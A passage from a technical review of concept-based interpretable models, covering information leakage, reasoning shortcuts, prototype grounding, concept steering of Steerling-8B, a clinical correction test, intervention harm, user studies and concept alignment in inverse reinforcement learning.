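| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about it. The standard models were almost always right, so they must have got the shape from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the minimal models' lower accuracy is not a defect, because the concepts don't contain enough information to do better. The minimal models' variables still predicted the concepts about as well as the standard models' did.

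Standard models also kept information that the task didn't need. The angle of the 3D scene had nothing to do with the object's shape, but knowing these models' variables still reduced uncertainty about the angle by about a fifth. The minimal models' variables didn't reduce it at all. This matters for privacy and fairness, since a model may retain information about people even when its training task doesn't require it.

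The results for photographs are much weaker. Leakage in CIFAR-10 hardly changed, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still difficult to remove completely for highly varied data. Ordinary text is at least as varied as photographs, so it may present the same difficulty.

A low score can also mislead, because it covers only the attributes that were tested. With the lowest $\gamma$, leakage in the 3D shapes fell to 2.5%, but the model still classified every shape correctly. The score covered the colours of the floor and walls, so the variables could still encode the shape.

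### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't deny that models leak, but argues in this position paper that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. The argument starts from completeness. A set of concepts is complete if the input adds nothing about the answer once the concepts are known:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0.$$

In practice, sets of labelled concepts are rarely complete. Someone who wants to recognise reptiles may have labels for colour and size but none for scales. A model that uses only the labelled concepts will then make mistakes, and people will probably prefer a less transparent model that works. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a useful model needs a way to pass on information that the labels leave out.

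Such leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has a part $\bar{C}_i$ that an intervention changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves unchanged. $R$ stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript $-i$ means "all concepts except $i$".

- **Sufficiency**, $I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$, requires the remainders to contain everything relevant to the answer that the concepts miss.
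- **Localisation**, $I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$, requires the part that people can edit to contribute what its concept contributes, no more and no less.

The moderation filter fails on localisation because its answer sits in the very number that the moderator edits.

To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that sets every concept to its true value during training and then penalises mistakes on the task. This directly encourages sufficiency, because the model can reduce the loss only by storing the missing information somewhere that interventions don't overwrite. Localisation is harder to train for, and Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it emerges because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

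The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model used independent training and had hardly any leakage. The other was a hybrid, trained with the new term, that had 500 unlabelled variables in addition to the 22 concepts.

| | Little leakage | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept score (100 is perfect, 50 is chance) | 93.9 | 93.7 |

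Espinosa Zarlenga also found that correcting concepts improved the hybrid more. Without the new term, corrections had almost no effect on some leaky models, and adding the term fixed this.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five variables with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the low-leakage model shared 4.3 of them, about as many as two low-leakage models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the new term, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga infers that the hybrid uses concepts in much the same way as a model people already consider interpretable.

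These experiments show that corrections can be useful despite leakage. They also give a good reason to use the hybrid in settings like bird identification or radiology, where the user mainly wants correct answers and a way to supply missing facts.

### What an auditor needs to know

An auditor deciding whether a model is safe needs to know that nothing important reaches the output without a label, which is a much stricter requirement than accuracy under correction. The hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the low-leakage model was wrong. The two models recognised the concepts about equally well, so most of that gain must have come from the unlabelled variables. The similar top-five lists don't rule this out, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

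The sufficiency condition can work against safety. Suppose a company trains a moderation filter on past decisions, and its moderators were harsher on posts in one dialect. The dialect then helps to predict the decisions, so if no concept covers it, sufficiency requires the unlabelled part to include it. The filter could then discriminate against posts in that dialect even while meeting both conditions for benign leakage and responding perfectly to every correction.

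Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the safety concerns as legitimate but argues that neural networks in general learn such shortcuts. This is true, but developers propose concept models partly to fix problems of neural networks in general. Espinosa Zarlenga also says that with an incomplete set of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong if the model uses only its concepts, because they then completely determine its predictions, even though those predictions will more often be incorrect.

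Still, the critics of leakage don't have a method that would satisfy the auditor either. Almudévar and colleagues' remedy removed leakage in the artificial images but hardly any in CIFAR-10. Models that write text need some unlabelled information, and if developers keep it in a known place, an auditor can switch it off and see which decisions change. But Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with the spare variable suggests that the labelled variables may leak as well, so the auditor would have to test those too.

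### The right answer through the wrong concept

A variable can also represent one clear concept, but the wrong one. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies this in neuro-symbolic models, where a neural network recognises concepts and logical rules derive the answer from them. Usually only the answers have labels.

Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop if the light is red or there are pedestrians on the road. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will get every decision right, even on a training set that covers every situation, so more data of the same kind won't correct it. If engineers then reuse the concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, which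 they define as a solution that fits the training answers as well as any solution can but gives the concepts the wrong meaning.

They also show how to count the possible solutions. Let $g$ be the true combination of concepts, $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and $\alpha$ the way the network reads each combination. The network gets every answer right if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

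for every combination in the training data. With only "pedestrian" and "red light", there are four combinations. The car may go in just one of them, so the network has to read that one correctly. It can read each of the other three as any of the three that mean "stop", which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions. One is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

Applying the remedies that Marconato and colleagues analyse to this small case gives the following counts:

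| Remedy | Solutions left |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Different situations must get different readings | 6 |
| A second task depends only on pedestrians | 4 |
| Both of these | 2 |
| Concept labels for two of the three "stop" situations | 3 |
| Concept labels for all three | 1 |

The first of these remedies means training the network to reconstruct the input from its concepts. In their experiments, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even with large, unbiased datasets, and found no remedy that works in every case. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to models that also learn how to get from concepts to answers. It derives conditions under which training recovers the intended concepts and finds that existing methods often fail to meet these conditions, even with several remedies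 combined.

When the data fit more than one meaning of a concept, the model's probabilities can at least reflect that uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) summarises this line of work. Ideally, the network would spread its probability evenly over all the meanings that fit the answers, for example by combining several networks trained to give different readings. The car's network would then split its probability between a pedestrian and a red light, which is a useful warning to anyone who wants to reuse the concept.

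Concept bottleneck models have less of this problem because their concepts are labeled, but the labels often cover only part of what a model learns. Steerling-8B, for example, has chunk-level labels and unknown concepts.

### Checking concepts against examples

Because right answers and high concept accuracy don't show what a variable responds to, it would help to look at the evidence for each concept directly. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, designed an image classifier that allows this. It classifies an image in four steps:

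1. A segmentation model cuts the image into parts, such as the individual objects in a scene.
2. A network compares each part with a limited set of learned example pictures, called prototypes, and selects the most similar one.
3. The part takes over the concepts attached to that prototype, such as "small", "yellow" and "cube", each as a plain yes or no.
4. The last step predicts the answer from these concepts.

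The prototypes and their concepts form a table that a person can read. "Red" means, by definition, that some part of the image resembles one of the prototypes marked "red". If the self-driving car worked this way, its table might contain a picture of a pedestrian next to the words "red light", and anyone could spot the mistake.

Colamonaco and colleagues also have the model recompute each prototype's internal representation from its picture, so the representation can't contain anything that the picture doesn't. Halfway through training, they replace every prototype with the most similar image part from the training data, which keeps the pictures realistic.

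The model was slightly less accurate than a standard concept bottleneck. Its accuracy was 63.4% against 63.6% for bird species, and 78.5% against 81.3% for concepts on celebrity faces. To test whether people could repair such a model, the researchers trained one on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels. Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A standard bottleneck has no comparable way to find and fix a misunderstood concept.

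The table shows what the model compares an image with, but a neural network still computes the similarity. A person looking at a prototype of a face with brown hair can't tell whether the network matches new faces by hair colour or by lighting. Colamonaco and colleagues also found that adding prototypes made the model more accurate but gave people more to inspect.

All the tests used images. A text model could perhaps use short passages as prototypes, but sarcasm and tone often depend on a whole conversation, which is hard to cut into parts. Nobody could check a table of all 33,732 Atlas concepts by hand, but an auditor might be able to check the few dozen that matter most for safety, if the developer had built the model this way.

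## Changing behaviour by editing concepts

Even when a concept variable is labelled accurately, people can control a model through it only if changing it produces the behaviour the label suggests and affects nothing else. The fourth claim in the chain is that it does, and the evidence for this is much stronger for some kinds of change than for others.

### Two ways to edit

One way to change the model's behaviour is to set the concept variable to a chosen value. In the earlier example, setting "fishing" to 0 lowered the logit by 1.6, but raising "fishing" from 0.8 to 1, the highest value Steerling-8B allows, would add only 0.4. The edit also happens after the transformer has finished, so it can't affect the transformer's computation until the changed text becomes part of the context.

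The other way is to add the concept's direction to the hidden state while the transformer is still working. Madsen and colleagues scale the learned vector $K_c$ to a length of 1, which gives the direction $e_c$. At every masked position they then change the hidden state to

$$h + \gamma e_c$$

in each layer from a chosen one onward. A positive strength $\gamma$ amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it. The strength has no upper limit, and later layers can respond to the change.

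The same injection strength $\gamma$ affects some concepts much more than others, because their directions align differently with the output weights. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues therefore find the token whose logit the direction raises most and choose $\gamma$ to make that logit rise by a fixed target amount. If one unit of the "fishing" direction raises the logit of "lure" by 0.5, more than that of any other token, and the target is 5, then $\gamma$ is 10. This calibrates a single injection, but repeating the injection in many layers makes the total effect larger and harder to predict.

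Researchers already steer ordinary language models by adding directions, so Madsen and colleagues exaggerate when they write that steering "is not possible in other existing models". In those models, the direction has to be estimated, for instance by comparing hidden states from texts with and without the wanted quality. Steerling-8B's direction is one of the model's own parameters, so it needs no estimating. That could be an advantage, but Madsen and colleagues report steering scores only for their method, prompting and unsteered text, not for steering with an estimated direction.

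### Why plain subtraction fails

To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its direction with a negative strength and also lower the logits of words associated with it. The obvious way to lower them is to subtract the direction's effect on each token. If $a_v = e_c^{\top} W_v$ is the alignment of token $v$ with the direction, a subtraction of strength $s$ gives

$$\ell_v - s\,a_v.$$

But many tokens have a negative alignment, and subtracting a negative number raises their logits. For a concept called "academic and commercial publishing", plain subtraction promoted the unrelated words "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only positive alignments:

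$$\ell_v - s \max(0, a_v).$$

The table shows both rules with invented numbers and $s = 2$.

| Token | Original logit | Alignment | Plain subtraction | Positive part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| journal | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| breakpoints | 2 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

Plain subtraction makes "breakpoints" the most likely word, and the second rule leaves it alone.

The second rule still acts on words regardless of their meaning in context, so it would also make "journal" less likely in a sentence about somebody's diary. It also subtracts the same amount whether or not the concept is active at that position, so it differs from setting the concept variable to 0. The contributions that Steerling-8B reports don't predict the rule's effect.

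*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), a post for Guide Labs, illustrates suppression with a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit. Normally the model suggests legal action and an attorney. Suppressing "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" is meant to stop it from mentioning the concept at all. A company worried about giving legal advice might want that, but the tenant had asked about a legal problem with a landlord. Guide Labs presents suppression as a way to correct harmful behaviour, but its steering scores measure only amplification.

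### The developers' tests of Steerling-8B

In a first test, Nguyen amplified 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored each text on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it was written. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and moderately lowered the quality score, from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen also demonstrates combining several concepts ("concept algebra" in the post), but the scores only cover steering one concept at a time.

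Madsen and colleagues later tested 72 random concepts and included the obvious alternative of putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. They combined the two scores, each from 0 to 2, using the harmonic mean, $2/(1/a + 1/b)$, which is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
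| Before mid-training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before mid-training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering Steerling-8B expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them. This counts against the idea that a model built from concepts is controllable by design, because Steerling-8B already had the concept layer and still needed special training to respond to edits.

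Steering training uses two extra losses. The first applies at positions where the training procedure injects a concept. It is $-\ln k_c$, where $k_c$ is the concept's activation, so it falls from 3.0 at an activation of 0.05 to 0.1 at an activation of 0.9. The second loss falls as the model gives more probability to the concept's lifted words, which are unusually common in texts about it. This stops the model from activating the concept without changing what it writes. However, it may also teach the model to scatter these words through a text, which a judge could easily mistake for expressing the concept.

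The rise from 1.020 to 1.148 was measured across the whole of mid-training, so steering training accounts for only part of it. In a smaller experiment with 10 billion tokens of mid-training, the score was 1.088 without the steering phases and 1.189 with them. Most of that difference came from better text, which scored 1.139 rather than 0.989, while the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so the steering phases seem to do little harm to general ability.

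Steering the model after mid-training scored only about as well as prompting it before mid-training. Madsen and colleagues give no prompting score for the mid-trained model, which writes better and would probably have done better with prompts too. Taking the harmonic mean of two averages can also hide failures. Suppose half the texts score 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half score the reverse. Both averages are 1, and so is their harmonic mean, even though every text failed on one measure. When Madsen and colleagues instead averaged the harmonic means of individual texts, the mid-trained model scored 0.963.

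Steering could still be worth having where prompts are unreliable, for instance because a user can override them. None of these scores tests that.

### Control in smaller concept models

Sun and colleagues set concept variables directly in their text generators. They set the concept they wanted to 100 and all others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and had a separate classifier check the category of the text. The table compares the success rates with those expected by chance if all categories were equally common.

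| Training text | Concepts | Chance | Without adversarial training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| News | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% |

Without adversarial training, control is close to random for film reviews but two to three times better than chance for news and encyclopedia entries, so Sun and colleagues understate it when they call it close to random. With adversarial training, control over sentiment and subject is good, though these are broad categories and the models had to distinguish only a handful of concepts.

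They also built a chatbot with four concept variables. Two of them detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and the other two make the response harmless or harmful. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and 91% of interventions on the response worked. The 9% failure rate is high for a safety measure. Anyone with access to the variables can also use them to get harmful answers.

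Sun and colleagues' review classifier shows that an edit can succeed without making the model more accurate. They removed the concept "overpriced" because what counts as expensive varies between people and places. This turned 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. According to another language model, 79% of those reviews complained about prices, so the edit mostly affected the intended reviews. But the classifier had been about 98% accurate, so most of these reviews probably came with bad ratings, which the edited classifier now predicts incorrectly. Whether the edit is an improvement depends on if the goal is to predict ratings or to judge the food.

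With the protein model of Ismail and colleagues, researchers can test control over a property such as electric charge without relying on a judge's opinion. But a model has to learn a concept before anyone can control it, as the faulty version's failure with aromaticity showed.

### A clinical test

In all these tests, the user wants a different subject, tone or property. Correcting mistakes requires more, because the edit has to make wrong answers right without changing the answers that were already right. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this independently of Guide Labs.

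Steerling-8B read 400 patient cases and recommended what to do in each. A doctor had written 200 of them, 132 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 of these contained a hazard. The model detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and raised a false alarm in 78 of the 256 harmless cases (30%).

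For each case, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, leaving that case out of the comparison. They then set those concepts' activations to various values. The table covers the hazards the doctor wrote. Steerling-8B had detected 47 of these and missed 85.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detections lost | Hazards now detected |
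|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 39 |
| Hazard-related concepts set to high values from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 44 |

Steerling-8B did not detect more hazards than before at any setting of the hazard-related concepts. Picking hazard-related concepts was no better than picking concepts at random ($p = 0.84$). Oddly, switching the hazard-related concepts off counted as the best of the main settings.

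Chance may explain much of this. The baseline answers involved random sampling, and Basu and colleagues mention switching to deterministic generation for only two of their later methods. If Steerling-8B flagged a random 36% of these hazards on each run, a second run with no edit would "correct" about 36% of the misses and "lose" about 64% of the detections. The results for random concepts, 31% and 62%, are close to those figures.

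Several other features of the test make it hard to generalise from:

- Steerling-8B was a base model, with no training in following instructions. With a false-alarm rate almost as high as its detection rate, it could barely do the task, so there may have been no hidden competence for an edit to bring out.
- Basu and colleagues scored answers by looking for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". This missed advice addressed to the care coordinator, such as contacting the patient's provider. A better set of phrases raised Steerling-8B's detection rate from 35% to 43%. The researchers argue that the scoring treats edited and unedited answers alike, but an edit that merely changed the wording could still count as a correction or a loss.
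- They describe the model's concepts as medical, although most of Atlas has nothing to do with medicine. They also chose concepts by statistical association, so the 20 "hazard-related" ones need not have been about hazards.
- They set concept variables directly. Guide Labs' own tests add directions to earlier layers, which is the kind of edit that its steering training prepares the model for.

Basu and colleagues explain the failure by inferring that the concepts contribute very little to the output, since 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01. That doesn't follow, because the remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27 noticeably active concepts per case, which is roughly what one would expect when most concepts have nothing to do with a given message. A more worrying result is that the concepts they edited had nearly the same average activation in detected cases (0.053) as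 in missed ones (0.051), so someone reading those variables would have had little chance of seeing why the model missed a hazard.

### The other methods in the clinical test

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary language model trained to follow instructions. It detected 65 of the 144 hazards.

| Method | Strength | Misses corrected (of 79) | Detections lost (of 65) |
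|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation patching, layer 22 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Activation patching, layer 22 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Truthfulness vector, layer 23 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Truthfulness vector, layer 23 | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Random direction | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The sparse autoencoder had no effect, although 3,695 of its features were statistically associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the change. But they had trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, compared with tens of millions in other work, and on average 1,455 of its features were active at once. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a well-trained autoencoder could do.

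Activation patching and the truthfulness vector are almost the same method. Both take the average hidden state for detected hazards, subtract the average for missed ones, and add the resulting direction while the model runs. They differ mainly in which layer they use. The researchers chose the layer for patching with the "logit lens", which applies the output weights to intermediate hidden states to show which words those states make most likely.

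The truthfulness vector gave the best result, a net gain of 15 detections. The effect looks real, because a random direction at half the strength made the results worse. The figure may be somewhat too high, though, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards they then tried to correct. The table also leaves out harmless cases, so a method that made the model recommend an ambulance for everybody would correct every miss and lose no detections, and its false alarms would not be counted.

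Basu and colleagues describe a gap between what Qwen represents internally and what it does. Their probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning it ranked a random hazard above a random harmless case 98% of the time. They compare this with the 45% of hazards that Qwen detected, but a ranking score and a detection rate measure different things. Most hazards also came from the doctor's cases and most harmless ones from real messages, so a probe that only recognised who wrote the text would reach about 0.83. A probe on Qwen's first layer reached 0.96, so simple differences in wording may explain much of the result. There may well be a gap, but this experiment doesn't show how large it is.

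The clinical test doesn't rule out correcting a model's judgement with concept edits, but it was the only independent attempt to correct Steerling-8B in a practical task, and the edits made the model worse. Guide Labs' own scores for topic don't show that such edits can improve its judgement.

### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Even a perfectly informed person can do damage by correcting a concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call this intervention harm. For a set of corrected concepts $S$, they define it as

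$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

where $R_S$ is the model's average error after the correction and $R_\varnothing$ its average error before. A positive value means that the truth made the model worse.

They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even in a model whose leakage is almost benign by the standard of sufficiency and localisation. One of them, Espinosa Zarlenga, proposed that standard.

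A small example based on their proof shows how this happens. Suppose a risk score is 1 point for fever plus 10 points for a stiff neck. Fever is a labelled concept but stiff neck is not, so the model needs an unlabelled variable to track it. Training happens to produce a variable that is 0 if the model's fever estimate and the stiff neck agree (both present or both absent) and 1 if they differ. The model can still compute the score correctly, because its last step can work out whether the patient has a stiff neck from the fever estimate and this variable.

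Now take a patient with a fever and no stiff neck, whose true score is 1. The model misses the fever.

| | Fever | Unlabelled variable | Stiff neck, as the last step infers it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | – | no | 1 |
| Model's estimate | no | 0 (they agree) | no | 0 |
| After a doctor corrects the fever | yes | 0 (they agree) | yes | 11 |

The doctor corrects the fever estimate accurately, but the unlabelled variable keeps its old value, which meant "no stiff neck" only when combined with the wrong estimate. As a result, the error grows from 1 point to 10. If the model misjudges fever in 1% of patients, correcting all of those mistakes raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.

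If the unlabelled factor is worth $b$ points and the model gets the concept wrong with probability $p$, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from $p$ to $b^2 p$. Localisation holds exactly, and the shortfall in sufficiency shrinks to zero as $p$ does. The harm can therefore be arbitrarily large if $b$ is large enough, even when the model almost meets the standard.

This is a constructed worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how often real models behave like this. The same patients get wrong scores before and after, but the errors are much larger after. However, the mechanism requires only an unlabelled variable whose meaning depends on a labelled one. Steerling-8B also holds its residual fixed when somebody edits a concept variable.

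### Training models to accept corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier remedy prepares a model only for the case where every concept has been corrected. In practice nobody corrects them all, least of all in a model with tens of thousands, so Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for corrections that hurt along the way. During training they pick a random set of concepts that are already correct, correct one more, and compare the losses:

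$$\max(0,\ \text{loss after} - \text{loss before}).$$

If the extra correction raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.55, the penalty is 0.15. If it lowers the loss, the penalty is zero. The procedure prevents this penalty from altering the concept estimates, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by distorting those estimates.

On artificial data with five labelled concepts, 84% of the possible orders of correction passed through a harmful stage without either remedy. The researchers then trained models on the bird photographs with 80 sets of 50 concepts and tried 512 random orders of correction for each set.

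| | Earlier remedy only | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful stage | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Average of the worst rise in loss | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species identified correctly | 78.2% | 78.1% |

With both remedies, the remaining harm is tiny on average and accuracy barely falls. But in half of the correction orders, the model still does worse at some stage than it would with no corrections. Concept error was also slightly higher than in a model trained with neither remedy (0.146 against 0.141). Harm was generally greater when the labelled concepts left out more of what the task required. This is a concern for language models, whose labelled concepts leave out a great deal, and nobody has yet tested the new penalty on one.

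### The people who do the correcting

Verghese and colleagues, like Koh and colleagues, took the true concept values from the dataset. A real user has to notice that a concept value is wrong, know the right one and be willing to enter it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied this with 705 people recruited online in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*

In one study, participants decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, using visible features such as a striped chest. Each person judged 10 items with one of four levels of support and got no feedback on their answers. The model used six concepts and classified 8 of the 10 items correctly.

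| Support | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant difference between them. For sparrows, only the two kinds that included concepts were significantly better than no support, but they weren't significantly better than the model's answer alone. The evidence that showing concepts with the answer helps more than showing the answer alone is therefore suggestive at best.

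People tended to edit the concepts that the model had got wrong. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. With the emails, where whether a message conveys time pressure is partly a matter of opinion, they changed 22% and 9%. Even in the easier sparrow task, they left two thirds of the wrong concepts uncorrected.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which is significantly better than with the model's answer alone ($p = 0.049$). Those who chose to edit may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because excluding the non-editors made no such difference for emails. But the two tasks differ in many ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

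For oversight, the items that the model got wrong matter most. Participants who could edit the sparrow concepts judged 60% of these correctly, or 65% when those who made no edits are excluded. Going by their overall score, people with no support must have got roughly 70% of the same items right. Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference, so the model may not have misled anyone, but there is no sign that editable concepts made people better at catching its mistakes than they would have been alone. The conditions were also favourable, since the researchers had checked by hand that every concept was visible in the sparrow photographs.

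### Why topic is easier than judgement

It makes sense that steering works best for topic and style. A text is about fishing largely because it contains words about fishing, so a direction that raises the logits of those words in every sentence is nearly enough to change the topic. The edit doesn't have to depend on the context, and small errors hardly matter.

A correction depends on the case. Making "emergency" more active would push Steerling-8B towards recommending an ambulance for a patient with a cold as well as for one with a heart attack. To help only the second patient, someone has to know which concept the model got wrong in that case, and the model has to use that concept as that person expects. Small classifiers with a few clearly visible concepts come close to meeting both conditions, as the X-ray and sparrow experiments show. No one has yet shown that editing a language model's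 concepts makes it reliably better at a difficult judgement.

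## Why shared concepts come before shared values

The last claim in the chain, that people can express their values through a model's concepts, presupposes that the person and the machine describe a situation in the same way. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that people and machines must agree on concepts before they can agree on values, because what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. A machine that ignores those concepts will misread their values.

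For example, someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one without wanting to be hit by a bicycle. An observer who assumes that everyone understands bike lanes may conclude that the person wants to be hit.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most from a given set of rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by inferring the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. For example, a program that observes someone avoiding spinach at home can infer that they dislike it, and then predict what they will order in a restaurant.

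The program compares possible reward functions $R$ using Bayes' rule. If $\zeta$ is the observed behaviour, then

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R).$$

$P(R)$ is how plausible the rewards were beforehand, and $P(\zeta \mid R)$ is the probability that someone with those rewards would behave this way. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". Calculating $P(\zeta \mid R)$ requires a model, $T$, of what each action leads to. Standard methods assume that the person knows the true $T$ and plans almost perfectly with it.

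Rane and colleagues drop the first assumption. People save effort by planning with a simplified picture of the world, $\tilde{T}$, which the researchers call a construal. Their method infers the construal and the rewards together:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T}).$$

### The walker and the unlocked building

In their main example, Alice wants a coffee. She prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could walk through one of the buildings, which is unlocked, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

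An example with invented numbers illustrates how the two methods differ. Suppose the observer watches three trips. On the first, the street to the bakery is open and Alice goes to the bakery. On the other two, the only way to the bakery is through the unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. If she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favourite 90% of the time. If she thinks she can reach only one, she goes there. Before the trips, the observer considers all four combinations in the table equally likely.

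| Alice prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | no | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | no | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard method uses only the two "yes" rows and gives a 90% probability that Alice prefers fast food. The joint method uses all four rows and gives an 83% probability that she prefers the bakery.

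Without the first trip, the joint method would give the bakery a probability of only 36%, because someone who doesn't know about the door goes to the restaurant whichever place she prefers. Taking the construal into account makes the observer less overconfident, but it can't replace missing evidence.

The observer in this example already has the concept of an unlocked building but doesn't know that Alice isn't using it. A list of named concepts, like the one built into a concept bottleneck model, therefore solves only part of the problem. The machine also has to work out which concepts a particular person is using at the time.

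### Tests in mazes and with people

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in three grid mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks that stood for buildings, some with "notches" that a walker could pass through. The four walkers differed in which goal they preferred and whether they understood the notches.

The difficult case was a walker who preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches, and so reached it in only one of the three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. For the walkers who understood the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

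The researchers then showed the same walks to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70% correctly inferred the walker's preferences, and at least 98% did so in each of the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but these correlations cover only four cases, so they are weak evidence. The instructions told participants that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. The study therefore shows that most people can use this explanation when they know about it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

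The researchers gave the joint method similar help by specifying which feature a walker might overlook. They acknowledge that real situations have countless more features, and that such a simple model would clearly not be enough there.

### What the bound says

Rane and colleagues also use a formula by Viano and colleagues (2021) to limit how much reward a system can lose in the real task by ignoring the person's construal:

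$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. A reward $n$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, where the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The mismatch $d$ measures how far the person's beliefs about the world are from the truth. It is the largest value, over every action in every situation, of the sum of absolute differences between the believed and true probabilities of the outcomes. If a door opens 95% of the time and the person thinks it always opens, the mismatch is 0.05 for "opens" plus 0.05 for "stays shut", or 0.1.

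If each step earns between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

| Discount | Mismatch | Bound on the loss | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
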